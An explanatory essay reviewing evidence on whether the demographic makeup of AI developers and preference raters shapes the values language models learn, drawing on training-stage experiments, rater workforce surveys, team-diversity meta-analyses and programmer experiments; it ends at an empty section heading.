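# Does demographic diversity among developers and raters change the values AI models learn?

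## How raters and developers put values into a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them about contested issues, such as whether to restrict immigration, whether abortion is wrong, and how much economic growth to give up for the climate. The answers often lean one way. This leaning comes from the people who wrote the text on which the model trained, from *raters*, who judge the model's outputs for pay or on request, and from *developers*, who design, train and test the model and write the raters' instructions. A recurring question in AI ethics is whether a different mix of genders, ages, ethnicities and nationalities among raters and developers would change how the model leans.

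Much of the evidence that people cite on whether diversity changes a model's values comes from research on how well diverse teams perform, or on whether a system makes more errors for one group than for another. A team can perform better, or a face recogniser can make fewer errors on dark skin, without any change in the answers a chatbot gives about immigration.

### One question, followed through training

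Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' answers to contested questions change during training. They illustrate their method with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

Training starts with *pretraining*. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the immigration question, it might produce an op-ed, a forum argument or five more questions. At this stage, before raters have compared any answers, any tilt in the output reflects what millions of people wrote and which sources, languages and filters developers chose.

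The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers assemble prompts with example answers and train the model to make each answer more probable given its prompt. If the examples answer political questions with balanced lists, the model becomes more likely to do the same. The result depends on the judgement of whoever writes the examples and of the developer who picks the dataset, which can affect political answers even if it isn't about politics. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small base model, Llama-3 3B, on two popular datasets meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and 72.3% of the relevant items in it were neutral in stance. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of the run. Alpaca consists of machine-written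 examples, 67% of which supported whatever the topic was. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a pro-immigration answer by 0.15.

Then developers collect *preference data*, records of which of several outputs raters judged better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers buy this data. The developer signs a contract with a data vendor, and the two agree on intricate instructions full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor's workers deliver ratings in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

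On the immigration question, a rater might have to choose between an answer that sets out arguments on both sides and one that defends open borders. Developers have already decided nearly everything else, including the prompt, the instructions, the scale, and the model version that wrote both answers. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. Training then used only which answer the rater preferred, so weak and strong preferences counted the same.

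Two methods turn these records into a changed model. The older one first trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score *r* predicting how highly people would rate it. A standard formula links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned version:

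maximise: average r − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

Developers set β. With a large β the model stays close to what fine-tuning made of it, whatever the raters preferred.

The newer method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), skips the reward model. For each recorded pair of answers, training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the fine-tuned model. The raters' judgements therefore shape the language model directly, but developers still choose the algorithm, its settings, when to stop training and which version to release. Many developers also use another model, usually guided by written principles, to make some of the comparisons instead of people. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

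### What counts as a learned value

*Learned values* are the consistent leanings a trained model shows about what is good or right when it answers contested or sensitive prompts. The definition covers only behaviour, so it applies whether or not a model holds values as a person does. It excludes plain facts, such as the current immigration rate, but includes views on whether to close the border.

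Bhatia and colleagues measured such leanings with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. They drew five answers per question from the model and had another model, GPT-4o, estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. A model's value on immigration is the average of those probabilities over all answers to the 50 questions. A result of 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose would count as a pro-immigration value, and the difference between results before and after a training stage shows how far that stage moved the model. The method's weak point is that GPT-4o has its own tendencies in what it classifies as neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%, which suggests that gross errors are uncommon but is weaker evidence against a slant that GPT-4o and the researchers might share.

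The other common method is to give the model opinion-poll questions and compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people in a country or group. This shows whose opinions the answers resemble, but not which stage of training produced the resemblance. A model's choice among fixed survey options may also differ from what it writes in open conversation.

### Kinds of diversity, and two routes

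*Composition* means the shares of different demographic groups in a rater pool or a team. *Demographic diversity* means differences in gender, age, ethnicity, nationality and similar traits. It does not imply diversity of opinion or expertise. Ten economists of ten nationalities may all favour open labour markets, while ten men of the same age from the same town may be evenly split on the question. A company that hires a doctor, a lawyer and a physicist to grade answers adds expertise, but may not change the rater pool's demographic diversity or range of opinion.

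*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, separately records the demographics, stated preferences about chatbots, and ratings of live conversations of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions from this dataset. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They differed widely on the importance of value alignment, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This spread shows diversity of opinion, but a separate calculation is needed to find how much of it follows demographic lines.

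People's judgements reach the model in two ways. Raters mostly work alone, and a formula, such as a majority vote or an average, combines their judgements, so more raters from one group means more judgements from that group. Developers agree on a set of instructions or a choice of dataset by arguing in meetings, commenting on one another's drafts and deferring to managers. The number of developers from each group doesn't predict whether any one of them will change everyone's mind or stay silent.

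Because raters never confer, the statistics of sampling and voting apply to them. Research on work teams, such as a finding that diverse teams share more information, applies to developers but not to raters. A sentence in the instructions also has wider reach than one rater's choice, because it affects all of the many thousands of choices that raters record.

### Who the raters and developers are

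For a long time, the standard picture of raters came from InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training method led to ChatGPT. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, estimates that the workforce today is probably in the tens of thousands. Its size can't be determined from public data.

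The same report gives one of the few demographic breakdowns available, from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Of those who gave their gender, 52% were women, 39% men, 6% genderqueer or nonbinary and 2% transgender. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 80% were White, 10% Hispanic or Latino, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander, 8% Black and 3% Native American, with some choosing more than one. A third of respondents reported a disability. Median pay was $15 an hour. Median time with the current employer was one year, so the makeup of a worker pool probably changes over time.

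These figures should be read with caution because of how the researchers recruited respondents. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks, which favours people with grievances and people with connections. Respondents worked for 28 vendors and included search-quality raters, whose judgements may never affect a chatbot. The survey also covers only one country, while the industry hires in Kenya, India, Venezuela and the Philippines as well. Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate who built an interactive map of this labour, says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most knowledge of data workers comes from anecdotal reports by authors and journalists.

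Part of the work has moved to better-paid trainers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) covers start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to models. Recruiters for this work look for expertise, which may well be changing the demographic mix of trainers, but neither account measures that change.

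Companies disclose little that would help show whether raters' demographics affect a model's values. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items. On average, the companies satisfied 31% of the items about how they acquire training data. IBM satisfied all of them, Google 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. One item covers the pay, location and legal protections of the people who produce the data, but not their demographics, so a company can earn full marks without disclosing anything about its raters' gender, age or ethnicity. Outsiders cannot work from the ratings themselves either. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

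In their academic study, Kirk and colleagues documented every participant and matched their British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The full pool still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English. Participants also received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, whereas commercial raters follow detailed ones. They may therefore have disagreed more than a company's raters would.

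The public record on developers is even thinner. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of people working in AI, notes that there is little research on their experience and that estimates of the gender balance rely on public professional profiles and aggregate industry and government data. *The U.S. AI Workforce*, an earlier analysis of census survey data by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that the White share of workers was slightly higher than among all employed people in every job category except one technical category. These figures cover the whole country and include commercial and product staff, so they do not show who takes part in choosing a laboratory's fine-tuning data. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed even an organisation chart for the teams behind their main model.

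The United States may soon collect less employment data too. Olson (2026) reported in *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly forms on which larger employers count staff by sex, race and job category. Savage and Olson (2026) reported in *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection* that most of the 22 speakers at an August hearing opposed the plan. The six in favour argued that the reports are a burden and push companies towards discriminatory hiring. Ending the forms would be a modest loss for the study of AI, because none of their ten broad job categories, which range from executives to service workers, isolates the people who train models.

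### What must hold for composition to matter

With so little known about who the people are, most of the argument has to run through mechanism. For the composition of a rater pool to change a model's learned values, four things must all be true:

1. Raters from different groups judge the same outputs differently, under the instructions they actually receive.
2. The difference survives the aggregation rule that combines their judgements.
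3. Training picks the difference up.
4. Later stages of training do not erase it.

A failure at any one point breaks the chain. Studies most often report large gaps between groups' ratings, but these gaps show only that the groups judge differently.

Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues show how training can fail to pick up differences in raters' views. In two widely used preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took much the same stance and differed mostly in length, tone or style. A rater who sees two equally neutral answers on immigration cannot express a view on immigration by choosing between them. In the researchers' interpretation, training on these datasets changed models' stances little. That slightly understates the effect, since one variant of DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

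The researchers then built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and always marked the supportive answer as preferred. DPO raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a reward model, on the same pairs, left that probability unchanged, most likely because of the penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model. Reducing that penalty with a smaller β allowed more movement. When the researchers reversed the labels, DPO shifted the model only partway towards opposition. The models were small by current standards, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the labels were artificially unanimous. A real change in the makeup of the rater pool would change only some of the labels, so its effect should be weaker than the shifts in this experiment.

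The demographics of a development team affect a released model's values only if they change a decision the team makes, that decision changes the data or the method, and the effect lasts until release. The last two conditions look easier to meet for developers than for raters, because developers choose the fine-tuning data, and in these experiments fine-tuning set stances that later training mostly left in place. It is much harder to establish whether a team's demographics affect which dataset it picks.

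## What demographic diversity does to a team's work

Developers choose datasets and write rater instructions in teams, and researchers in psychology and management have studied mixed teams since at least the 1960s. They have studied executives far more often than machine-learning engineers, and they have mostly asked whether mixed teams perform better, not which values they build into a product. The research is still useful here because it covers whether people who see a matter differently say so and whether their teammates take it up, and much of the developers' influence depends on both.

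### How differences can inform a team and divide it

Researchers used to disagree about how diversity affects teams. Those who studied decision-making argued that a mixed team has more knowledge to draw on because people with different backgrounds know different things. Social psychologists argued that people sort one another into "us" and "them", which leads to less trust and more quarrels in mixed teams. Studies supported both views. In *Work group diversity and group performance*, Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004) combined them in the *categorization-elaboration model*, a theory of work teams that much later research has used.

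The helpful process in the theory is *information elaboration*, in which one member tells the others something, each of them works out what it means for their own part of the job and reports back, and the team combines the results. In a surgical team, for example, the surgeon says how long an operation will take, the anaesthetist works out what that requires and tells the others, and the team changes the plan.

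Suppose developers are writing instructions for raters on judging answers about immigration. One developer, whose parents were refugees, knows that a term the draft treats as neutral is an insult in some communities. The team gains from this knowledge only if that developer brings it up, somebody asks about it and the draft changes.

The harmful process is *social categorization*, in which members sort each other into "us" and "them". According to the theory, this sorting does little damage unless members start to favour their own subgroup. They then trust the others less, cooperate less willingly and share less information with them. Such favouritism is more likely when several differences line up, for example when all the engineers on a team are men and all the marketing staff are women. Researchers call such a dividing line a *faultline*.

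The theory's main claim concerns how the two processes connect: bias between subgroups disrupts elaboration. The harm therefore doesn't simply get subtracted from the benefit. A rough formula, which simplifies the theory a good deal, would be:

gain from diversity ≈ (useful things only some members know) × (share of them the team discusses and combines)

If bias leads a team to use almost none of its members' combined knowledge, it hardly matters how much they know. The same mix of people can therefore do well under one manager and badly under another. According to the theory, any kind of difference can set off both processes, contrary to an older rule of thumb that differences in expertise help and differences in gender or ethnicity hurt. The theory predicts gains mainly on complicated tasks that require a team to process information and reach a decision. Choosing training data seems to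 fit that description fairly well.

### An experiment with split information

Homan, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2006), in *Bridging Faultlines by Valuing Diversity*, tested whether a team's beliefs about diversity affect how it uses its members' knowledge. They divided 184 students at the University of Amsterdam into 46 groups, each with two men and two women. Each group had 30 minutes to list portable items that would help people survive in a desert, and had to explain each choice.

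The researchers first created a faultline. They gave everyone a fake personality test, told all the men that they had an "M" personality and all the women that they had an "F" personality, and seated the men opposite the women. They then varied two things at random:

- **Who knew what.** The researchers had twelve pieces of information about desert survival. In some groups every member received all twelve. In the others, everyone received the same four, only the men received another four, and only the women received the last four. Each group as a whole always had all twelve.
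- **What members believed.** Some groups read that, according to research, mixed-gender groups make better decisions and get on better. The others read the same about single-gender groups.

Two judges scored the average quality of the items on each list, using an expert ranking as the standard. A compass earned one point out of twelve, because the information made it clear that people should stay where they were. Two judges also watched videos of the discussions and scored how each group used the eight pieces of information that, in the split groups, only some members had. A piece scored 0 if nobody mentioned it and 5 if someone combined it with another piece, for example by proposing an aluminium tent to give shade and reflect light as a signal.

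| Information | Belief | Quality of list (0–12) | Elaboration (0–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between men and women | Mixed groups do better | 7.20 | 31.55 |
| Split between men and women | Single-gender groups do better | 6.04 | 24.70 |
| Known to everyone | Mixed groups do better | 6.70 | 23.64 |
| Known to everyone | Single-gender groups do better | 6.64 | 24.54 |

Beliefs made a difference of 1.16 points, more than one standard deviation, when the information was split, and almost none when every member had all of it. Among the groups with split information, those that elaborated more also wrote better lists. Once the researchers accounted for elaboration, the effect of beliefs was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that beliefs work by getting people to share and combine what they know.

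The experiment provides only limited evidence about demographic diversity. All 46 groups were mixed, so it did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones. The men and women knew different things only because the researchers had given them different information sheets. In a real development team, a colleague of another gender or age may or may not know something relevant that the rest don't. The best-performing groups also did not do statistically significantly better than the groups in which everyone had all the information. Each condition had only 11 or 12 groups, and the key result only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

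### The average across many teams

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest meta-analysis (a statistical summary of existing studies) on the subject so far. The researchers searched in 13 languages and collected 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They registered their methods before collecting data, which left them less room to pick the analysis with the most attractive result.

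A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a team's diversity has no linear relationship with its performance. In the table below, *cognitive* diversity covers traits such as education, personality and personal values, and *job-related* diversity covers members' functions and length of service.

| Kind of diversity | Number of correlations | Average correlation with performance | 80% credibility interval |
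|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | .024 | −.167 to .215 |
| Demographic | 1,105 | .014 | −.178 to .205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | .020 | −.171 to .212 |
| Job-related | 786 | .042 | −.150 to .233 |

These averages are very small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with diversity, and for demographic diversity that share is about 0.02%. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

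The credibility interval describes how much the true correlation varies from one result to another, after allowing for chance. About a tenth of true correlations for demographic diversity should lie below −.178 and about a tenth above .205. The more diverse of two teams would perform better about 44% of the time at the lower value and about 57% of the time at the higher one. These effects are modest, but a company would notice them over many teams.

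Wallrich and colleagues trace 91.7% of the variation in correlations to differences between results from the same sample of teams, and only 1.7% to differences between samples. The same teams can therefore yield quite different correlations, depending on which trait and which measure of performance the researchers pick. So the interval doesn't prove that some kinds of team gain from diversity while others lose.

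Earlier meta-analyses also mostly found small average correlations between demographic diversity and team performance, but slightly negative rather than slightly positive ones. Wallrich and colleagues list eleven of these analyses. In 2009, Joshi and Roh reported a correlation of −.03 for differences in gender, ethnicity and age across 39 studies, with worse results for gender and ethnic diversity in sectors where most workers were alike. In 2010, Stahl and colleagues found that cultural diversity had a correlation of −.02 with general performance but .16 with creativity.

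The newest figure is positive, but there are reasons not to rely on that. Wallrich and colleagues found only about a third as many significant negative correlations for demographic diversity in the published studies as their model predicted, which suggests that such results are less likely to be published. When they removed 23 papers with signs of reporting errors, the average for demographic diversity was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all of these figures also come from observing existing teams, so performance may affect diversity instead, as when a profitable firm can afford to recruit more widely.

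An average correlation would also miss a curve, because it measures only straight-line relationships. If a moderate amount of diversity were best, the correlation could be near zero. Of the 534 English-language reports in the collection, 33 included a check for curves, but only one included a proper test for a turning point.

### Conditions that help or hinder

If the categorization-elaboration model is right, the conditions under which a team works matter more than the average. Wallrich and colleagues tested many of these conditions. Cognitive and job-related diversity had better results when tasks were more complicated, but demographic diversity did not. Research and development teams, probably the closest match to AI developers in the data, had an average correlation of .058 across all kinds of diversity, compared with .020 for other teams. The average was .056 for results that depended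 on creativity or innovation, but the researchers again found no such advantage for demographic diversity.

The link between demographic diversity and performance did vary with a country's *power distance*, the degree to which its people accept that power is unequal. The link was more negative where power distance was greater. Wallrich and colleagues take this as a sign that teams should spread authority so that members can voice distinct views. That reading is plausible, but they used national culture as a stand-in for how teams shared authority, because few studies described who held it.

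The link between demographic diversity and performance was somewhat more favorable on objective measures than in ratings by team members, managers or outsiders, so some people may rate mixed teams too low. The link did not clearly vary with how long a team had worked together or how closely its members depended on one another. Each of the conditions that the researchers had chosen in advance to test explained less than 5% of the variation.

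Wallrich and colleagues could not test two of the conditions that seem most important in theory. One is *diversity climate*, or whether an organisation treats differences among its staff as valuable. The other is *psychological safety*, the sense that one can speak up without suffering for it. Few studies reported either, and those that did described only teams with good conditions, so there were no teams with poor conditions to compare them with. The Amsterdam finding about beliefs therefore could not be checked in the large data set. A good climate could also matter in companies, or the effect could be limited to students who spend half an hour together. *What Moderates the Effects of Workplace Diversity?*, a review that also starts from the categorization-elaboration model, found many studies of such conditions but no clear answer about which of them make diversity beneficial.

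### Do two effects cancel out?

A near-zero average could mean that real gains and losses cancel out, or that demographic differences have little effect on most teams. Wallrich and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they collected data only on outcomes. To decide between the two, researchers have to measure what happens inside teams.

In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor analysed 218 non-experimental studies of 37,192 teams using structural equation modelling, which estimates a whole chain of links at once. Their chain ran from diversity to social categorization and information elaboration, and from there to performance. If the effects through these two processes cancel out, diversity should increase both.

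The later links in the chain were mostly strong. Teams with more social categorization had much less elaboration (a coefficient of −.58) and did worse on objective performance measures (−.26). Teams with more elaboration received better ratings (.26), though the link with objective performance was not significant. But the links from diversity to social categorization and elaboration were close to zero. The only significant one was a slightly negative link between ethnic diversity and elaboration (−.07). Multiplying that by .26 gives an effect on rated performance of about −.02. Reineke and colleagues conclude that cancellation doesn't explain the small averages. On their figures, divided teams do perform worse, but demographic diversity seldom causes the division.

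The evidence for this is limited, even with 218 studies in total, because each link from diversity to a team process rests on only 7 to 19 of them. Few researchers had measured social categorization directly, so Reineke and colleagues used low cohesion, commitment or identification with the team as a proxy. A team can lack cohesion for many other reasons, including a bad manager. In many studies, team members themselves reported on both cohesion and communication. People who like their team may rate both highly, which would make the relationship (−.58) look stronger than it is.

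Another meta-analysis, of 406 effects from 38,304 teams, came to a partly different result. It found that demographic diversity (in age, gender, ethnicity and nationality) is associated with more social categorization, but found no support for a link with elaboration. The strength of the relationships varied with the team's education level, occupation and industry.

The two analyses disagree about whether diversity divides teams, but perhaps not by much. Reineke and colleagues' simple correlations with social categorization were .05 for age diversity, .06 for ethnic diversity and −.01 for gender diversity. The first two are in the same direction as the other analysis's result, but are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Neither analysis found that demographic diversity increases elaboration, which counts against cancellation because cancellation requires a gain in elaboration to offset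 the friction.

A defender of the categorization-elaboration model could reply that bias may have stifled elaboration in many of these teams, so that an average over teams with good and bad conditions would show no gain. Checking this requires studies that measure both social tensions and the exchange of information in the same teams and test how one affects the other. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, reviewed 172 studies published since 2004 and found that few do so. More than half used the idea that the two affect each other in their theoretical argument, but only 23% took measurements that reflected it. In 87% of the studies, the measurements did not treat the idea in the same way as the introduction.

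Reinert and colleagues, who include Homan, who helped develop the theory, also found that researchers use the same concept in incompatible ways. Some treat a team's habit of reflecting on its own methods as a result of diversity, while others treat it as something a team needs before diversity can help. A manager who holds the first view can leave a mixed team to reflect by itself, but one who holds the second has to organise the reflection. After two decades, the theory's central claim is still plausible but has been tested surprisingly little.

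### From performance to values

Nearly all of this research measures how well a team performs, whether by return on assets, share price, a supervisor's rating or a sports team's share of wins. Higher is better on each of these measures. There is no agreed better or worse for a chatbot's stance on immigration, and two teams can do equally good work while pushing that stance in different directions.

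Two teams could each write clear instructions for raters, finish on time, and have raters follow the instructions consistently. One team might tell raters to prefer answers that list arguments on each side, and the other might tell them to prefer answers that put the rights of migrants first. The teams would score equally in a study of performance, although their instructions could lead models to learn different values.

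Wallrich and colleagues found no significant link between a team's performance and differences in its members' personal values. This means only that, on average, neither like-minded teams nor teams with differing values did noticeably better at the tasks researchers had studied. A like-minded team and a team with sharply opposed values could still write different policies on abortion.

The correlation of .014 is between diversity and team performance, so it doesn't settle whether developers' backgrounds affect the values a model learns. Arguing that AI companies should hire more diverse developers because diverse teams perform better overstates the evidence, and any claim about values would still need a separate argument. The tiny correlation also doesn't prove that developers' backgrounds can't affect a model's values. As Wallrich and colleagues point out, the moral and legal case for equal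 opportunity doesn't depend on whether diverse teams perform better.

The findings about elaboration apply better to AI development than those about performance, because they concern whether people exchange what they know. They suggest that a company can't count on a more mixed team to discuss its choices more thoroughly. If the developer with refugee parents says nothing about the insulting term, hiring that person has not changed the instructions. Giving members a reason to value one another's views, as Homan and colleagues did, may matter more than adding members. However, that experiment is weak support for a hiring or management policy.

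But a developer's values can also reach a model without any discussion. One person may choose a fine-tuning dataset alone, or a manager may overrule everyone else. Bhatia and colleagues compared two ordinary datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and showed how far the choice between them can move a small model's answers on immigration. If people's backgrounds affect such choices, a team's composition could matter even when the team never discusses them. Friction might also have an effect, for instance if a divided team keeps last year's instructions to avoid an argument.

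Team research doesn't show how often any of this happens, because researchers rarely compare the content of what teams produce. To do that, they need to give developers of different backgrounds the same task and examine what they build, as a few experiments with programmers have done.

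## Whether developers' demographics show in the systems they build

The largest of these experiments, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), predates the wide use of chatbots and did not involve language models. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a program to predict how well people do at mathematics from the sort of details that appear on a job application. Because each prediction can be compared with a true score, the experiment provides evidence about errors and fairness, not about learned values.

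### An experiment with 400 engineers

About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. The rest were freelancers the researchers hired online. Of all the engineers, 71% were men. About half (52%) were East Asian, 28% were White, 15% were Indian and about 5% were Black or Latino. Few were complete beginners, and 31% of the bootcamp participants had worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

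Each engineer received background details and maths scores from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, wrote a program that learned from them, and used it to predict the scores of 20,000 other people. Altogether the programs made 8.2 million predictions. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The first group received a biased sample of people to learn from.
- The second received a representative sample.
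- The third received the biased sample and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased sample, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on ways to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

In the trial's public registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the flaw in the biased sample as a selection bias against women. If such a sample included men of all abilities but mostly women who struggle with maths, a program that learned from it accurately would predict low scores for women in general, whoever wrote the program.

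The researchers also varied the incentives. Students' grades depended on how accurate their predictions were for a representative group of people, even for students who had learned from the biased sample. Within each of the four groups, some students had to reach a higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. To detect bias, the researchers compared predictions with true scores and ran the programs on pairs of applicants identical except for gender.

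Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased data. Engineers who had representative data did better, and a third of that improvement came from greater effort. They worked more hours and responded more strongly to the incentives, probably because an hour of work achieves more when the data are good. This suggests rewarding developers for fairness may do little if the company gives them poor data.

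The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their scatter. If three programs predict 220, 240 and 260 for a woman whose true score is 250, their average is 10 points too low. If a reminder changes the predictions to 235, 240 and 245, the typical error shrinks, but the average is still 10 points too low. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

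Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test is a timed sorting task that is supposed to reveal automatic associations, in this case between gender and careers.

This result does not show that there is no difference. Women made up 29% of the 400 engineers, so each of the four groups had only about 29 women. The whole experiment had about 20 Black or Latino engineers. It could easily have missed a modest difference, particularly one by race. The incentives may also have limited the influence of personal outlook, because everyone was graded on matching the same true scores. A developer who writes instructions on what makes a good answer about abortion has no true scores to match, so background could matter more there. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption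 that women will write fairer code simply because they are women.

### How averaging can make a mixed group more accurate

Two male engineers' prediction errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so the men's programs tended to go wrong on the same people and in the same direction. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore gave better results than averaging two men's, although the women's programs were no more accurate than the men's.

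The mathematics is short. Take two equally accurate programs whose errors each have variance *s*² (a measure of how large the errors typically are) and whose errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of the two errors is:

(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

If *s*² is 1 and the errors of two men's programs have a correlation of .6, averaging reduces the error variance to .80. If the errors of a man's and a woman's programs have a correlation of .3, averaging reduces it to .65. The typical error, measured as the square root of the variance, falls by about 11% for the first pair and 19% for the second. These correlations are made up for illustration, but averaging always helps more when the correlation is lower, and it doesn't help at all when the correlation is 1.

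This benefit doesn't require discussion. In the categorization-elaboration model, a mixed team gains only if its members exchange what they know, but these engineers worked separately and a formula combined their predictions. But averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. If the same biased sample leads both programs to predict women's scores 10 points too low, the average will also be 10 points too low.

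The public registration mentions comparing code by men with code by others, but not checking whether errors correlate within groups. The correlation finding may therefore have come from exploring the results, and another experiment to replicate it would be useful.

Averaging different developers' models to cancel out their errors is also hard to do with a chatbot. A company usually releases one model that many people built together, so there are no separate models to average. Even if there were, and one favoured open borders while another favoured closed ones, their average would be a moderate stance on immigration. That is a third position, and there is no true score to show that it is more accurate than the other two.

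### What programmers say they would do

The reminder in this experiment did little to reduce bias, but a similar message can change what programmers say they intend to do. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, recruited 263 programmers in the United States for a five-minute online experiment. Half read that leading experts think programmers share the responsibility for making AI fair, and the other half read that experts consider it a job for specialised teams, companies and governments. All then rated their agreement with nine statements about correcting bias, such as a promise to act to prevent harm to marginalised groups.

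On a scale of 1 to 7, the programmers' intentions averaged 5.36 after the first text and 4.72 after the second. The text mattered mainly for programmers who were less supportive of equality between social groups. Those who were more supportive expressed strong intentions after either text. Women were on average more egalitarian than men, scoring 2.00 against 3.19 on a scale where higher numbers mean more acceptance of inequality.

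Hiring more women may not make systems less biased. Cowgill and colleagues examined actual code and found no such advantage. Their finding doesn't contradict the survey, which involved different people and tasks. An engineer can sincerely want to correct bias and still not notice it in the data, or not know how to fix it. The survey may also exaggerate the effect of the message, since participants were told what experts think a programmer should do and then immediately asked what they would do.

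### Pairs of students choosing features

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied how teams decide what a system should do before anyone writes code. They randomly assigned 54 software students to 27 pairs. Each pair spent about an hour on a list of possible features for a fictional bank's loan-approval AI, rating each from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfairness (such as flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny) and eight were neutral.

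Afterwards the students privately filled in a demographic questionnaire. The researchers compared pairs by sexual orientation because this gave two groups of similar size: 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member and 14 in which both members were heterosexual. The figures below are averages per pair.

| Measure | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Heterosexual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features with the top rating (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
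| Unfair features with the lowest rating (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Pro-fairness score: sum of the two rows above (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features with a middle rating, 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Unfair features with a middle rating, 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Errors: lowest rating for a fair feature or top rating for an unfair one | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected about one more unfair feature each, while the heterosexual pairs were quicker to give fair features top priority. Overall, the first group scored 0.42 points higher out of 16 on the pro-fairness measure. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

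The difference in errors is even less convincing, because the published figures don't add up. Any of the 16 ratings that was neither correct nor in the middle must have been an error. Subtracting the correct and middle ratings leaves 2.23 errors for the pairs with an LGBTQ member (16 − 6.92 − 5.54 − 1.31) and 2.21 for the heterosexual pairs (16 − 6.50 − 5.00 − 2.29), which is practically the same number.

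The students' written reasons differed somewhat more. Pairs with an LGBTQ member wrote more about inclusion, and heterosexual pairs wrote more about the project's value and feasibility, though both kinds of pairs mentioned the bank's profit. Even if this difference is real, it could come from what individual members know or care about rather than from mixing, since a pair of two LGBTQ students would also count as diverse in this study. Students interested in fairness may also have been more likely to volunteer. The paper's title claims much more than the numbers support.

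### What AI teams report about themselves

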